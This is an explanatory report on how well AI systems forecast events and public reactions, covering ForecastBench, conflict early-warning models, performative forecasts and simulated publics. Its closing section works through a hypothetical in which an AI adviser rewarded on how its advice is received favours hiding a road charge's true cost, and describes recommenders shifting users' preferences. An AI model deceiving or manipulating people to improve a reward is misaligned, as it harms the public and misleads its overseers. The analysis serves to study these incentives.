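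Small samples are another problem. In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with unusually good records, compared its forecasts for 16 US Senate races with prices on the betting market Polymarket. Its forecasters' average score was 0.086 and the market's was 0.101 (lower is better), counting a still undecided race in Alaska as a Democratic win. About two-fifths of that gap comes from Iowa, where the forecasters gave the winner a 52 percent chance and the market gave him 43 percent.

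### Why accuracy misleads for rare events

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested forecasts of whether violence would escalate in 660 cases. Violence escalated in 132 of them, so a forecaster who always predicted no escalation would be right 80 percent of the time but would miss every escalation.

Researchers therefore often use a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of warnings that prove right) with recall (the share of escalations that the forecaster warned about):

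F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A forecaster that always predicts yes has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.333, while one that always predicts no has an F1 of 0. A forecaster that scores much below 0.333 has therefore done worse than one that predicts yes every time.

Other measures can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.93 for its conflict model over a 36-month forecasting window. This means that, given a random place that will see conflict and a random place that won't, the model ranks the first as riskier 93 percent of the time. But peaceful places are so numerous that a model can rank places well and still raise mostly false alarms. The same model's average precision, roughly the share of its warnings that prove right across different warning thresholds, was only 0.27.

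### Level with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for a small group of people who were unusually good at predicting events. Half of a system's score comes from "dataset questions", which a program generates from data series such as share prices and counts of violent events. The other half comes from "market questions", taken from websites where people bet on or forecast events.

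In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity for November 2026 by extrapolating from past progress.

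*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports forecasting scores on a scale where always answering 50 percent earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models with no special tuning just over 61. A forecaster would get 68.9 by giving a 68.9 percent chance to everything that happened and a 31.1 percent chance to everything that didn't. The best forecasters, human or AI, are much better than guesswork but far from perfect.

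The forecasting site Metaculus compares professionals with AI bots more directly. The table shows how many points per question a team of ten leading bots gained or lost against a team of ten professionals. The scores come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and all but the last confidence interval come from *FutureEval Spring Results*.

| Season | Bots against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
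|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). The last interval is a rough calculation from that p-value. It is consistent with a real advantage of several points for either side, but not with a gap as large as the one in 2025. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

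An AI won a Metaculus Cup, one of the forecasting site's seasonal tournaments, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on political questions. He now thinks they are close, but compares results like those from the Cup to exhibition matches (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

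### Are these the right questions?

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in human forecasters, disputes the claim of parity, but its main objection is reasonable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues that many of the benchmark's questions concern data series with long histories and clear base rates (how often something has happened in the past). Good Judgment's clients mostly ask about new political situations with little data.

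The institute accepts that dataset questions may favour AI, but argues that market questions often require judgement about novel, one-off events and that an AI system now leads on those too. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that the institute's own examples of market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone with the right database can estimate sensible odds for either.

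This objection matters less for conflict than for other kinds of backlash. Good Judgment classes the number of casualties in an ongoing war as a data question in disguise, but a forecast of that number would still be useful to an army. The objection matters more for questions such as whether drivers will organise against a new kind of road charge, which is closer to what Good Judgment's clients ask.

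Good Judgment also points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and worked largely alone, although research has found that they do better in teams. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment grows less reliable over time, and has promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

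A more serious worry is that some AI systems may owe their scores to other people's forecasts. The institute found that when it showed GPT-4.5 the market's forecasts, the model's answers matched them almost exactly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 ForecastBench entrants and found none that demonstrably beat the market price it was given, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters also failed this demanding test, so failing it doesn't prove copying. But an AI adviser would have no market price for whether a particular village will turn against a foreign army, and the benchmark doesn't show how well it would forecast that.

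Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares probabilities for political events from experts, Metaculus users and three AI companies. The comparison should be a more relevant test once enough outcomes are known.

### Early warning of armed conflict

Conflict researchers were forecasting violence with statistical models long before language models could. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University developed one of the leading systems, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS). Each month it forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, using past violence, economic and climate data, geography and political institutions. According to PRIO, VIEWS correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024.

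That record is less impressive than it sounds. Wars tend to last, so repeating the previous year's list would probably get several countries right. The model in *The Currents of Conflict* used only past patterns of conflict, and only the best version of VIEWS beat it, by a small margin. Most of the accuracy of such systems seems to come from data on the previous year's violence.

VIEWS also gives conservative forecasts of how bad a war will get. Its central estimate for Ukraine in 2026 was 28,300 deaths, less than half the 59,600 recorded in 2025 by the time PRIO published the forecast. For Sudan it was 4,300, even after more than doubling in a month, compared with about 7,200 recorded in 2025. The estimates are low partly because the model allows for the chance that a war will end.

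A single number also doesn't show the risk of a very high death toll, which matters most to a client. An estimate of 100 deaths could mean that about 100 people will almost certainly die, or that there is a one in ten chance of 1,000 deaths and a nine in ten chance of none. For this reason, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* invited researchers to forecast the whole range of outcomes. It noted that most early-warning systems still give only point estimates.

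Predicting where within a country people will die is harder. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts 77 countries, about 40 percent of the total, with at least one conflict death in the year to July 2025, so a warning that a country will see some violence is not very informative. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts for the first half of 2023 on a map of the Kenya–Somalia border divided into small squares. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, a rival model predicted this in 8, and it happened in 7. The VIEWS map looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. This is one example, chosen to show the rival model's strengths, but the blurring fits the other evidence.

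### Language models and escalation

Nemkova's July 2026 test compared two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, with a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that turns a few numbers into a probability. Each predicted whether deaths over a 30-day period would exceed the recent level by more than 30 percent, and the test covered 22 countries. The formula used eleven features of recent violence, such as total deaths and whether they were rising, but not the country's identity. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the precision and recall that Nemkova reports.

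| Forecaster | Warnings | Escalations caught (of 132) | Warnings that proved right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 256 | 78 | 30% | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 456 | 110 | 24% | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 273 | 68 | 25% | 0.333 |
| Always warn | 660 | 132 | 20% | 0.333 |

Even the winner missed two in five escalations, and seven in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A commander who cancelled an operation after every warning would usually be responding to a false alarm.

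The comparison also put the language models at a disadvantage, because they received only the country's name and the dates. When Nemkova added the trend in violent events over the previous three months, their scores fell further, to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o. The logistic regression still had better information, including death counts for the latest weeks, but adding the trend should not have lowered the language models' scores.

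Both models date from 2024, and neither could search for news. Cassi's system does its own research and combines several models, so Nemkova's result doesn't show what current AI forecasters can do. It is still a good reason not to rely on older models like these to predict whether a war will escalate.

*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, August 2026) gave the same two models much more information. Its main test covered 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, each with conflict statistics, economic indicators and the output of other forecasting models. Llama's F1 score was 0.278 when it answered straight away and 0.379 when it first had to identify why it was uncertain and then take a matching step, such as comparing conflicting sources.

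The better version scored higher mostly because it warned more often. The published figures imply that it issued about 167 warnings, of which 44 were right, while the basic version issued 115, of which 25 were right. Always warning would have scored 0.347, within the margin of error of the better result. After calibration, the models' probabilities had a Brier score of about 0.166 in every version of the test, the same score a forecaster would get by quoting the average escalation rate of 21 percent every time (0.21 × 0.79).

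### Places that few people report on

Nemkova also counted English-language news articles per recorded conflict event from 2020 to early 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, a 224-fold gap. Language models learn largely from text like this, so their training data covers some wars far more than others.

The models' predictions seemed to follow each country's reputation. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries, which include Somalia and Yemen. GPT-4o never predicted it in the 120 cases from the four most-covered countries, Israel, Iran, Belarus and Poland, so it missed all five escalations there. Because each model gave the same answer every time for these countries, its predictions could not help anyone decide when to act in them.

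It is less clear that thin coverage caused this. Five escalations are too few for a reliable measurement, and Poland and Belarus had almost no armed conflict to predict. In the August study, Llama's basic version did much better on Somalia (0.427) than on Ukraine (0.167), although Ukraine had more articles in total than any other country in Nemkova's data. The logistic regression, which did not use the country's name, did about as well in little-covered countries as in heavily covered ones.

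Poor reporting also affects the records that researchers use to train and score forecasts. Both of Nemkova's studies rely on the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), which draws on news reports, charities and governments, and misses more events where there are fewer journalists. If nobody reports a revenge attack, a system that failed to predict it is scored as correct. This problem also affects logistic regression, because its features come from the same records.

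If AI systems compile the records, they may add errors. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, asked models to classify reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon. Four small general-purpose models were right 65 to 79 percent of the time for Nigeria and 62 to 70 percent for Cameroon. Two models trained on African conflict reports were right 94 to 97 percent of the time. But even these were more likely to treat violence as legitimate when state forces committed it than when other groups did so in similar circumstances. A forecasting model trained on such records could miss the incidents that turn people against an army.

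Current systems can fill some of these gaps by finding sources that earlier models would not have found, but only if somebody has written the information down. De Neufville describes an AI forecaster that read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents.

### Which reactions can an adviser forecast?

The evidence is most encouraging for base rates. De Neufville says that an AI system can do a week's worth of his research in half an hour, and can ground almost every part of a forecast in past events. A city that wants to know how often road charges are repealed might need several dozen comparable cases, and these systems are good at that kind of search. Someone would still have to decide which cases are comparable. Good Judgment reports that in its trials, language models wrote ambiguous questions and assumed data that did not exist.

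It is also reasonable to ask about near-term escalation, particularly in a war with good records. According to its *CAST methodology*, ACLED publishes forecasts of violent events in each province for the next six four-week periods, along with accuracy figures for earlier forecasts. An army could use the forecasts to see where violence is likely to rise, as long as it expected many false alarms. They cover battles, explosions and attacks on civilians, so they would not warn a council about protests.

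Small reactions are much harder to detect. In Afghanistan, a typical incident that harmed civilians seems to have added about half an attack over six weeks in a district that already had seven. A system could forecast the district's total quite well and still miss that change. Forecasting the total is also different from forecasting how many attacks one raid would add, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI's skill at such causal forecasts is still unproven.

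Reactions that leave no record are the hardest to forecast. A database of battles does not show, for example, that villagers have stopped talking to soldiers. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), the VIEWS team and UN Women have discussed extending the models to predict backlash against women's rights, but could not find a suitable dataset to train them on. The British, German and Canadian governments already use VIEWS forecasts, although they rarely tell PRIO how. If one of them asked an AI adviser how likely this kind of backlash was, the adviser would give a probability as easily as it would for an election, but nobody could yet check how often such answers were right.

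## Can an AI predict how people will react to its own recommendation?

An AI system can forecast whether a city will have a riot this week by looking up how often riots have happened in similar cities. An adviser that recommends a curfew has a harder task, because it must estimate how much the curfew itself would change the chance of a riot. Its forecast may also alter the outcome if officials or protesters act on it.

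### Why riots follow curfews

The adviser needs to forecast how much an action would itself change an outcome, which is called a causal forecast. Records of past decisions directly support only a conditional forecast, which is how likely the outcome is when someone takes the action, whatever their reason.

In this invented example, a country has records of 500 evenings in its cities. Tension was already high on 100 of them, and mayors imposed curfews on most of those.

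| | Riots with a curfew | Riots without a curfew |
|---|---|---|
| Tense evenings | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Calm evenings | 1 of 20 (5%) | 38 of 380 (10%) |
| All evenings | 33 of 100 (33%) | 48 of 400 (12%) |

Riots are more common after curfews because mayors impose curfews when they expect riots. If tension was the only sign of trouble mayors acted on, curfews reduce the chance of a riot by 10 percentage points on tense evenings and by 5 on calm ones. A system that gave a 33 percent chance of a riot after the next curfew would be well calibrated and could do well in a forecasting tournament. But a mayor who compared that with the 12 percent chance without a curfew, and took the difference as the effect of curfews, would abolish them.

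Comparing tense evenings only with other tense evenings solves the problem here because the records show which evenings were tense. A real mayor may act on an unrecorded rumour or phone call from the police chief. Adjusting for the wrong things also misleads. If the adviser compared only evenings with equally large crowds at midnight, it would miss much of the curfew's effect, since a curfew works by keeping crowds small.

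The adviser's recommendations can make the records obsolete. Liu and colleagues argue that introducing a predictive system amounts to a change of policy, because officials then make different decisions. If mayors started imposing curfews on calm evenings because the adviser recommended it, riots would follow far fewer than 33 percent of curfews, even though curfews had the same effect as before.

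### Asking "what if"

Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. The systems of the time did significantly worse when a question began with an "if", apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. Experts told Alexander that they expect gradual improvement and that AI is probably still behind the top superforecasters on such questions. The institute is preparing a better test, and several forecasting companies already offer conditional forecasts.

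The adviser could make a causal forecast by combining many conditional ones. It could estimate the chance of a riot for every combination of curfew and tension, then compare the combinations that differ only in the curfew. Ten yes-or-no variables give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Asking people for that many forecasts would be impractical, but an AI would only need more computing. Alexander says at least one company does something similar, but no study shows how well it works. The method would still fail if the important variable were missing from the list. Many of the combinations would also have no precedent, so those forecasts would depend on the model's general knowledge.

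A causal forecast is hard to check because nobody can observe how people would have reacted to the option that wasn't chosen. If a council phases in a road charge with rebates and the charge survives, the rebates may have saved it, or it may have been safe all along. The council can check its forecast for the phased charge against what happened, but it can't check its forecast for an immediate launch.

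The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again, so they can observe the outcome of each choice. This should show how much accuracy AI systems lose when they move from ordinary to causal forecasts. It is an open question whether they lose about as much in real politics, since the game's citizens follow rules that programmers wrote.

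### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces economists' worry about self-defeating forecasts to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people would react to them. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Herbert Simon reached a similar conclusion about election polls the same year.

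*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out the argument that a published forecast can come true even when people react to it. If *P* is the forecast and *R*(*P*) is the outcome after people react, the forecast comes true when *P* = *R*(*P*). At least one such *P* exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and *R* is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

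Suppose that publishing a riot probability *p* leads police and shopkeepers to take precautions, which change the true probability to 0.6 − 0.5*p*. The forecast is accurate only if *p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*. That means 1.5*p* = 0.6, so *p* = 0.4.

| Published chance of a riot | True chance after precautions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

A forecaster who forgot about the precautions would publish 0.6, the chance of a riot if nobody took any. The warning would prompt precautions, which would lower the true chance to 0.3. After 100 such warnings, there would be about 30 riots instead of the predicted 60, because the warnings would have prevented about 30. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the warnings were exaggerated. If the city stopped acting on them, the number of riots would rise back to about 60.

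The same thing could happen with the road charge. Suppose the adviser forecasts a 0.4 chance of repeal, the council adds rebates in response, and drivers grumble but pay. The next time the adviser forecasts a backlash, councillors may remember this forecast as a false alarm.

The forecaster has to know how strongly people will respond to a forecast to find the one that comes true. Palacio-Vera notes that this requires knowing how much people believe the forecast, which the forecaster may never find out. If people took half the precautions, the true probability would be 0.6 − 0.25*p* and the right forecast would be 0.48.

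Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Suppose police send reinforcements only when the forecast chance of a riot is 0.5 or higher, and reinforcements cut the actual chance from 0.6 to 0.2. Any forecast below 0.5 leaves the chance at 0.6, and any other forecast lowers it to 0.2, so no forecast can match the actual chance. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related problem in a broader model of a market economy, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

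Perdomo proves that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing its forecasts partly at random. In the example with reinforcements, it could publish a number just under 0.5 three times in four, and 0.5 the rest of the time. Riots would happen half the time (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5), as forecast. But the forecasts would be nearly useless, because they would all be about 0.5 when the true chance was either 0.6 or 0.2.

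### Learning or steering?

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning. In its example, a bank predicts that a borrower will default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually deal with such shifts by retraining the system on new data. In the riot example, if the system published 0.6, riots would occur 30 percent of the time, so the retrained system would publish 0.3. Riots would then occur 45 percent of the time, and after the next retraining 37.5 percent, and the forecast would gradually settle at 0.4.

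Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down in this way under certain conditions, including that outcomes are not too sensitive to the predictions. If each extra point of forecast risk cut the true risk by more than a point, the riot forecasts would swing further from 0.4 with each update.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes between improving a system's accuracy by learning how people behave and improving it by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Suppose a forecast of trouble attracts people who want to join in, so that if the system publishes a forecast *p*, the true chance of a riot is 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Only a forecast of 0.5 matches the true chance, and its average Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). Forecasts of 0 and 1 would both score 0.1, but a riot would follow one time in ten after a forecast of 0 and nine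 times in ten after a forecast of 1.

The honest forecast therefore gets the worst score of any number the system could publish, and a reward for accuracy does not favor peace over rioting. Perdomo proves more generally that a perfectly calibrated forecast can have the largest possible error when it influences the outcome it predicts.

An adviser can avoid some of this by giving the client a separate forecast for each response, such as 0.6 if the police do nothing and 0.3 if they send reinforcements. Choosing one response doesn't make either forecast false. But the forecasts have to estimate the effect of each response, and the affected public may still react if they find out about them. If a forecast of a 0.4 chance of repeal leaked, drivers might decide that a campaign against the charge is worth joining.

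### Rehearsing the reaction

Some developers try to predict reactions with a simulated public, a set of AI-generated personas that stand in for real people. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, describe a system of this kind from PayPal, meant for both product and policy changes. It works in four main steps:

1. It reads the documents that describe a change and maps the people, organisations and topics in them.
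2. It creates personas linked to that map, so that they represent groups with a stake in this particular change.
3. The personas post, reply and react to one another for several rounds on a simulated social network.
4. It writes a forecast and recommends one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate.

The researchers collected 50 real changes, ten for each action, and labelled each one by what eventually happened. For 16 of them, they also found a record of the public reaction at the time. They then used four AI models to judge how well the simulated reactions matched the real ones.

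The simulation predicted between 67 and 90 percent of the concerns that people had raised, depending on the judge. This is the best reason to use such a system, because a council could get a fairly complete list of complaints before announcing its charge and fix the easy ones.

The figure probably overstates somewhat how well the simulation predicts concerns. Khedar and colleagues took the real concerns mainly from press coverage, which tends to include the most obvious ones. They also did not measure how many of the simulated concerns nobody raised, so a system that listed every imaginable complaint would score 100 percent.

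Augur was much less successful at predicting whether people would support or oppose a change. The judges found that it got the direction right in 11 or 12 of the 16 cases (69 to 75 percent). Since 11 of the changes met real opposition, a system that always predicted opposition would have been right in 11 cases, at most one fewer than Augur.

The recommendations were worse. The system chose the action that matched the real outcome in 40 percent of the fifty cases when it ran entirely on Claude Opus 4.8, 36 percent on GPT-5.2, and 14 percent on a mixture of models. Guessing would get 20 percent. All three versions recommended "mitigate" far too often, in 62 to 80 percent of cases instead of 20 percent, and the GPT-5.2 version never recommended shipping a change as it was. Khedar and colleagues call this an "over-doom" bias.

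Much of the bias may come from how the developers worded the request. When they ran only the last step and added definitions of the five actions, Opus 4.8 recommended "mitigate" in 18 cases instead of 33, and its accuracy rose from 44 to 68 percent.

Khedar and colleagues also tested whether the simulation improved the recommendation. They gave four models either just the title of each change or the title and the simulated reaction. The simulation raised accuracy by an average of 5.5 percentage points, just short of the 6-point threshold for success they had set in advance. GPT-5.2 gained 20 points and Opus 4.8 lost 4. The average gain is also smaller than the 12-point difference between two Opus runs under nominally identical conditions.

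Opus 4.8 got 84 percent right from the title alone, possibly because its training data included information about some of these changes. If so, its score is weak evidence of how well it would predict changes that have not happened yet. The labels are another weakness, since the researchers assigned them in a single pass with help from Opus 4.8, one of the models they were testing. The systems did worst on the 28 cases decided by public reaction, which matter most for forecasting backlash.

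### Do simulated people think like real people?

An AI may predict public opinion better by estimating how a group's answers will divide than by playing individual members of the group. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two methods on 84 political questions and 20 demographic groups. In one, GPT-4o-mini answered each question 20 times as a member of the group. In the other, it estimated what share of the group would choose each answer. The direct estimate was closer to real survey results in 77 percent of cases, and it was cheaper.

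The role-played people were too similar to one another. This is a serious fault when forecasting backlash, because a furious minority can organise a protest even when the average person hardly cares. GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, but newer ones have a related problem.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that simulated Americans are too ideologically consistent. Their opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those of real people. The most recent closed model tested, GPT-6.1-Sol, was the most extreme, though it was tested on only one survey and with little reasoning. An AI adviser using such a simulation could overlook left-wing drivers who hate a road charge, even though a left-wing council may depend on their votes.

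Bang and colleagues partly corrected the problem by giving each persona stable disagreements with its own party. Telling the model to be more diverse mostly made the personas answer inconsistently.

A forecast of backlash also depends on how people change their minds, and simulated publics get this wrong in several ways. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) reports data on 526 American voters whose hostility towards the other party fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10 after they read balanced briefings and discussed them. Among AI personas given the same briefings, hostility rose by 0.50 with GPT-5.1, hardly changed with DeepSeek V3, and fell by 1.04 to 1.42 with three other models. A client's forecast could therefore depend on which company's model the client bought.

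Some of the gap may arise because the voters met and talked, while the personas in the main test only read. But another test suggests the personas were not responding to the arguments. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess, the personas' hostility fell by 0.75 with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than three times the change in the real voters.

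### Predicting experiments

In experiments, researchers assign people at random to receive a message or a programme, so those who did not receive it show, on average, what would have happened to the recipients without it. Researchers can then measure how accurate an AI's forecast of the effect was.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, *Nature*, July 2026). The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 ranked treatments well but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

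An error of that size could mislead the council. If phasing in the road charge cut the chance of repeal by 15 points instead of the forecast 30, it would be worth no more than launching at once. The city would have gained nothing from the rebates, even though the adviser was right that they reduce anger.

Simulations also tend to find effects that do not exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison with 156 earlier studies. AI models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but the models also produced statistically significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. An adviser with this fault would often predict reactions that would not happen.

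Newer models do better when they forecast the size of an effect directly than when they role-play the participants. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the published plans for economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. The table covers 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026.

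| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

Half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, which is less than 3 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that applies to half the population. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that turned out to be harder to predict, so a client could tell which forecasts to trust less.

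This is the strongest evidence that AI can make causal forecasts, and it makes Alexander's doubts look a little too broad. But the plans were detailed, and researchers had usually chosen programmes they had some reason to think would work. A trial also measures the average response of many separate people, whereas the backlash to a road charge depends on how one city reacts, and its newspapers and parties can turn scattered annoyance into a campaign. Few governments would randomly assign policies to whole cities to find out how often that happens.

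### From opinion to action

Backlash depends on what people do, but most of this research predicts what they say, and the two can be only loosely related. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) examines an experiment that tested 11 ways to encourage concern about climate change on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Among the real participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and taking action for the environment was only 0.11. Among participants simulated by GPT-4o-mini, it was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt included a theory of how values lead to action.

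The models seem to rely partly on people's beliefs to predict what they will do. In the road-charge example, a model might treat every driver who calls the charge unfair as a likely protester. It could also overlook a small group that has mild opinions but also a good lawyer who could challenge the charge in court.

Li and Ji found that checking simulated answers against a survey does not ensure that a model can predict changes in opinion. The three models they tested matched individuals' answers almost as well as simple statistical formulas did, but made errors about twice as large as the formulas' when estimating the effects of the treatments. When the researchers chose the prompt that best reproduced real answers, the estimates of those effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. A company could therefore show a council that its model closely matches last year's opinion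 poll and still sell it a poor forecast of how opinion will change. All three models were small and are now old, so current ones may do better.

Predicting even small reactions from individuals is hard. Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, asked 1,511 Serbians how they would react to 56 social media posts, and had 27 AI models predict the answers. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.29 at telling likes from dislikes. A conventional program that used the words of the posts scored 0.36. It had the advantage of training on real reactions, but a city with records of past complaints could train its own forecaster the same way.

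Some evidence about behaviour is more encouraging. According to *The AI interviewer*, Chen and colleagues reported that AI models predicted the outcomes of 276 economic field experiments with about 78 percent accuracy. As with Augur's 75 percent, how impressive that figure is depends on how well a simple rule would have done.

Political action is also hard to predict because people watch one another. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and gives bank runs as an example. A driver may refuse to pay a road charge only if thousands of others seem likely to refuse too. Two cities with identical opinions could therefore react differently, depending on whether the first refusals made the news.

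### Correcting a simulation with real people

Hullman and colleagues recommend combining simulated answers with a smaller number of real ones. Suppose 60 percent of 10,000 simulated drivers oppose a road charge. The city surveys 400 randomly chosen real drivers and simulates those same 400. If 45 percent of the real drivers oppose the charge but 58 percent of their simulated versions do, the simulation overstates opposition by 13 points. The corrected estimate is 60 − 13, or 47 percent.

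This can give a more precise answer than the survey alone, as long as the simulated answers track the real ones reasonably well. If they don't, the 10,000 simulated drivers add almost nothing.

The correction works for opinions because the city can ask about them before it decides, but it cannot observe refusals to pay a charge that does not exist yet. A trial in one district would let the city compare the simulation with some real behaviour, although drivers who put up with a six-month trial might still fight a permanent charge.

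## What happens when a system is rewarded for how its advice is received?

Developers train AI systems partly by scoring their outputs and adjusting the systems to score higher. A company that sells AI advice could base the score on how the advice is received, rewarding a system when clients rate its advice highly or when a simulated public reacts calmly to its recommendations. Both kinds of reward can encourage the system to deceive.

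### Three ways to improve a reaction

A city that expects drivers to resist a road charge can change the charge, for instance by adding rebates. It can change what drivers know or believe by explaining the charge or hiding part of its cost. Or it can make the charge harder to oppose, perhaps by banning demonstrations or announcing it after the deadline for a petition.

A system scored only on the reaction earns no extra credit for changing the charge itself. A rebate, an honest leaflet and a misleading leaflet all earn the same score if they reduce the chance of repeal equally. Only the misleading leaflet is manipulation, because it changes drivers' reaction by deceiving them while the city treats them as before.

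Suppose the council's adviser can also propose launching at once and hiding the cost, for example by advertising only the off-peak price and not disclosing the peak price and fees until the bill arrives.

| Option | Benefit if the charge survives | Chance of repeal | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 100 | 0.4 | 60 |
| Phase in with rebates | 80 | 0.1 | 72 |
| Launch at once and hide the cost | 100 | 0.05 | 95 |

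Hiding the cost scores 23 units higher than phasing it in, although drivers pay the same as they would after an open launch. Hiding the cost is the only option that has both the full benefit and a mild reaction.

An adviser that only minimised the chance of repeal would still choose the token charge on a single bridge, which has a 0.02 chance of repeal. But an adviser that maximises what the council wants, the benefit that remains after people react, scores concealment highest. Ranking options by expected benefit was harmless while people supplied honest options, but it becomes risky once the system can add its own.

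The 0.05 holds only if drivers never find out. If exposure always led to repeal, hiding the cost would still score higher than phasing in unless the chance of exposure were above about 24 percent (95 × 0.76 ≈ 72). That calculation leaves out the council's next project, which drivers may trust much less. And if the developer collects the score three months after launch, before most drivers have added up their bills, the system gets the full score whether or not they find out later.

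### Changing what people want

The formal version of this problem comes from research on recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see in a social media feed. A recommender that maximises clicks today shows people what they already like, but one that maximises engagement over several months can also increase engagement by changing what they like.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content suits them or because people who hold them strongly click more. A recommender trained on long-term engagement therefore has an incentive to move its users towards those preferences, even if nobody designed it to.

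The usual measures of engagement do not detect a recommender's influence on users' preferences, because they judge each item by the preferences the user has at the time, including any the recommender created. Carroll and colleagues suggest also judging the same items by the preferences the user would have developed without the recommender. For example, a user might value angry political videos at 0.9 after a year of recommendations, but would have valued them at 0.4 without the recommender. The usual measures would score the videos at 0.9, even though 0.5 of that comes from the recommender having changed the user's preferences.

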